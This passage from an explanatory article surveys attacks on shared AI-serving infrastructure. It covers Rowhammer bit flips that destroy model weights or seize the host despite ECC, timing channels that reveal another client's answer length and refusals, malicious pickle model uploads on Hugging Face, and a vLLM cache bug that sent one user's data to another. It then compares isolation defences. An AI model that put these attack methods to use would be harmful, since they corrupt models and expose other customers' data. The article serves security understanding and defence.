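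Trail of Bits made the attack easier to demonstrate by replacing one multiplication routine in llama.cpp, the open-source program that ran the model, with a version that keeps all of *x* in local memory. They argue that optimised GPU code commonly works this way. The attack would fail against a model whose weights the attacker cannot obtain.

The flaw affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. By January 2024, Imagination had released a fix, Qualcomm had patched some devices, Apple had fixed its newest processors, and AMD was still investigating. NVIDIA and Arm said their GPUs were not affected. This greatly limits the danger to cloud APIs, because NVIDIA supplies almost 90% of cloud GPUs, according to a figure cited in *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025).

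### Flipping bits in a neighbour's model

NVIDIA's GPUs have a different weakness, called Rowhammer. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell and refresh the charge many times a second. If a program opens the same row of cells often enough between refreshes, charge leaks from the neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. Rowhammer has affected ordinary computer memory for over a decade, and GPUHammer was the first attack to exploit it on a separate NVIDIA graphics card.

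Lin and colleagues tested an RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. They hammered four of its memory banks for about 30 hours each and found eight bits that flipped. The weakest bit flipped after about 12,300 activations of a nearby row within one refresh period.

One flipped bit can ruin a model. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, in which five bits hold the exponent. The highest exponent bit is worth 16, so changing it from 0 to 1 usually multiplies the weight by 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and dominates the weights around it. On ResNet50, an image classifier, such a flip reduced accuracy from 80% to less than 0.1%. Two other flips hit less significant bits and barely changed accuracy. The attacker can move the victim's data and try again, and on average eight attempts were enough to destroy more than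 99% of a model's accuracy.

The attack requires the attacker and victim to time-share one GPU with error correction switched off, and a memory manager that reallocates freed memory immediately. The attacker finds a weak cell in its own memory, frees the block containing it, and waits for the victim to load its model weights there. If the victim is a prediction API, the corrupted weights give every client of that replica bad answers until somebody reloads them.

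Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on an A100 server GPU or an RTX 3080 laptop GPU. They reported their findings to NVIDIA in January 2025. In July, the company urged customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the card can repair a flipped one (The Hacker News, 2025). On the A6000, ECC took up about 6.5% of memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10%.

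### From spoiled weights to control of the machine

Attacks published in 2026 target page tables, the records of which memory each program may use. If a bit flip changes the right entry, the attacker's program can read and write memory that belongs to others, and sometimes gain administrator rights on the host computer. The Hacker News (2026) reports that one of these attacks, GPUBreach, extracted secret keys from an NVIDIA cryptography library. It also took over the host while the IOMMU, the hardware that restricts which parts of main memory a GPU can reach, was switched on. According to BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer*, the researchers reported the attack to NVIDIA, Google, AWS and Microsoft in November 2025, and Google paid them a $600 bounty.

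ECC still stopped all of these attacks, but in August 2026 the GPUHammer team and a new co-author published an attack that ECC did not stop. The table uses the A6000 counts from *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026).

| Attack | Bit flips per GB | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined a model's accuracy |
| GeForge | 18 | Administrator rights on the host, IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Administrator rights on the host, IOMMU on |
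| GDDRHammer | 758 | Administrator rights on the host, IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Administrator rights on the host, ECC on |

Memory chips are designed to detect rows that a program opens too often, so attackers mix in decoy rows. Earlier GPU attacks opened the decoys as often as the rows that cause bit flips. GPUThor opens the decoys less often and reaches about 6.6 times GPUHammer's intensity. This produces so many flips that two or three sometimes land in the same 16 bytes, which the card's ECC appears to protect as a unit. ECC can repair one flipped bit in a unit and detect two, but with three it may produce a wrong value without reporting an error.

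With ECC on, the A6000 suffered about one double error an hour (23.5 a day in each bank tested). Each one stops every program on the card until somebody resets it. If a reset takes 0.3 hours, an attack that resumes after each reset keeps the card out of service for

0.3 / (24/23.5 + 0.3) ≈ 23%

of the time.

Administrator rights were harder to get. The search for suitable bits took about four days, and the attack itself then took less than two minutes. The researchers gained these rights only on the A6000, with no other customer on the card. Those conditions would suit an attacker who rents a whole GPU and wants to break into its host server. *GPUThor* flipped bits on all four workstation cards for which it reports results, but on none of the cards it tried with high-bandwidth memory, the type used in server GPUs such as the A100 and H100. Those server GPUs can also confine an uncorrectable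 error to the program that caused it. A triple error would still get past their ECC, if anybody found a way to produce one.

NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, but no patch exists. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computers among research institutions, summarises the notice for its members. NVIDIA does not regard ECC alone as a complete fix and now recommends using it with IOMMU protection. It also suggests data-centre cards where security matters more.

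### Timing a neighbour on another GPU

Customers with separate GPUs can't flip each other's bits, but GPUs in the same server still share other parts, such as NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between cards. *NVBleed* (2025) found that NVLink traffic leaks information even between virtual machines on Google Cloud. In a demonstration there, the attacker identified characters in another customer's 3D graphics with an F1 score above 88%, where 100% means no mistakes.

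Main memory is also shared. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, ran a program on one GPU that repeatedly timed reads of its own data in main memory. When a language model on another GPU wrote to many different places in main memory, those reads took longer. The slowdown lasted as long as the model was writing its answer, so the attacker could estimate the answer's length. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths, where 1 means a perfect ordering. When a model's refusals were shorter than its normal answers, the attacker could also tell whether it had refused, with up to 95.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

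The attack worked on models that constantly move data to main memory, such as those too big for their GPU. It gave no usable signal on a production set-up of vLLM with a separate cache program, where transfers came in bursts. Even against suitable models, it failed on about a third of new victim processes because the attacker could not separate one answer from the next. This would be harder still on a busy API, because with hundreds of answers in progress there would rarely be a pause to mark the start or end of the clinic's summary.

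### Uploaded models that run code

Platforms that host customers' models give them an easier way onto the machine. Some model files use pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as numbers, and a program that loads the file runs them. In 2024 Wiz, a cloud security company, tested this on Hugging Face, which stores models and runs them on request through its Inference API. Wiz uploaded a private model with hidden instructions and sent it a request, which made Hugging Face load the file.

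The instructions gave them control of the container, the sealed-off environment in which the model ran. They then found credentials and exploited common configuration mistakes in the surrounding cloud system, so they could reach other customers' models, data sets and hosted applications, according to Wiz's incident database. Wiz reported a similar route to other customers' data at Replicate, another hosting company, the same year. Hugging Face says it has fixed every problem the attack relied on.

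Such a file does its harm when the platform loads it, unlike the altered model graphs described earlier, so checking the model's graph would miss it. The platform can refuse file formats that contain executable code and treat every uploaded model as a hostile program. A provider that runs only its own models avoids this risk unless one of its files comes from an untrustworthy source.

### Faults in the software that keeps clients apart

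On a plain prediction API, clients reach all this hardware through the serving software. The software keeps clients' data separate mostly by recording which answer goes to which connection and which blocks of the KV cache belong to which request. One wrong entry in these records can send one client's data to another, without anyone guessing a prompt or measuring a delay.

In March 2023, a bug in a caching system let some ChatGPT users see the titles and histories of other users' chats, as Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Here is a GIFT*. OpenAI took the service offline to fix it. The leak was accidental, so it is not evidence that clients attack each other on purpose, but it shows that an ordinary software error outside the language model can expose users' conversations to strangers. In 2025, ChatGPT conversations also appeared in Google's search results, which exposed them to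 the public rather than to another client.

Shi and colleagues demonstrated a deliberate version in vLLM. They used a known flaw, CVE-2025-24357, to run their own code in an old release, then changed the function that looks up a request's KV cache blocks so that it always returned those of the first request. When two test users, Alice and Bob, introduced themselves to the model at the same time, both got an answer that began "Hello, Alice!" The GPU ran its usual programs on the wrong data, so a defence that looks for unfamiliar GPU code would have missed the attack.

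The experiment begins after the attacker has broken into vLLM, so it doesn't show that a client could break in with requests alone. Whether a client could do so depends on where the flaw is. A client of a plain prediction API cannot reach the code that loads model files, but the code that reads prompts, images and settings must process whatever the client sends. Shi and colleagues count 31 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in vLLM, seven in NVIDIA's serving program Triton, and 18 in PyTorch, the library that vLLM runs on. These totals are a poor guide to the risk from other clients because they don't separate flaws that a request can trigger from flaws that need more access, and widely studied programs tend to collect more reports. An attacker can exploit the prompt-cache timing leak in vLLM, CVE-2025-46570, with requests alone, but it reveals much less than control of the server would.

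Serving software also changes quickly. vLLM, which loads 244 shared libraries, received about 7,500 code changes in one year. A provider that thoroughly checks one version may be running a different one a week later.

### Which adversary each kind of isolation stops

Providers offer several stronger forms of separation, designed against different adversaries. In the table, "neighbour" means a customer who runs code on the same machine, and "operator" means somebody who controls the machine.

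| Measure | Another client of the API | Neighbour | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated replica | Stops | Partly stops, if others use the same server | Does not stop |
| GPU partitioning | Does not stop, if both clients use one replica | Partly stops | Does not stop |
| Confidential computing | Does not stop, if both clients use one replica | Partly stops | Stops from reading memory |

If the clinic rents a dedicated replica, the law firm's requests go to a different process, with a different cache, batch and queue. This leads to the idle time and lost batching described at the start, and other customers may still be using other GPUs in the same server. Song and colleagues found that a victim's GPU slowed the attacker's reads by hundreds of nanoseconds when both GPUs used the same memory controller, but by less than one nanosecond when they used different ones. A provider could therefore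 put customers on separate controllers, or rent the whole server to one customer.

GPU partitioning divides one card among several customers. NVIDIA's version, Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), gives each partition its own memory channels. Lin and colleagues point out that two customers' data then never share a memory bank, which rules out the attack in *GPUHammer*. But the separation is incomplete. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes earlier work in which two cooperating programs signalled to each other through a cache of address translations that partitions shared. *PAGE404* (2026) attacked the isolation between partitions through the hardware that moves memory pages. None of this affects the law firm and the clinic if they use the same model, because the provider would run it inside one partition and send both clients' requests there.

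Confidential computing encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the cloud company's administrators, or somebody who has taken over the operating system, cannot read it. NVIDIA's version assigns whole GPUs to a single protected virtual machine, so it also keeps other virtual machines off the card. But the clinic's note and the law firm's question both enter the same virtual machine. The serving software has to decrypt them there to run the model, and it can put them in one batch and one KV cache as usual. The law firm could still test a shared cache for the clinic's note by timing its own requests. The fault that sent Alice's name to Bob would also still happen in encrypted memory, because the program that mixed up their data is allowed to read it.

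GIFT, a system built by Shi and colleagues, puts a boundary inside the serving process. Each client's device splits the prompt into tokens and encrypts them with the client's key. vLLM schedules and batches the encrypted requests but cannot read them. A separate monitor decrypts the data just before it goes to the GPU. The monitor has about 5,600 lines of code, compared with 146,000 in vLLM. It runs only GPU programs that it has analysed in advance, and it records which client owns each region of GPU memory. It blocks any operation that would give private data two owners, so it would stop the server from answering Bob with Alice's cached text. The monitor encrypts each answer with the client's key before it leaves the GPU.

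This reduced throughput by at most 5%, or at most 10.7% when Shi and colleagues combined it with confidential computing. The one-owner rule, applied strictly, would also seem to forbid a prompt cache shared between clients and a quantization scale computed over a whole batch. Shi and colleagues leave timing attacks, denial of service and wrong answers to other defences.
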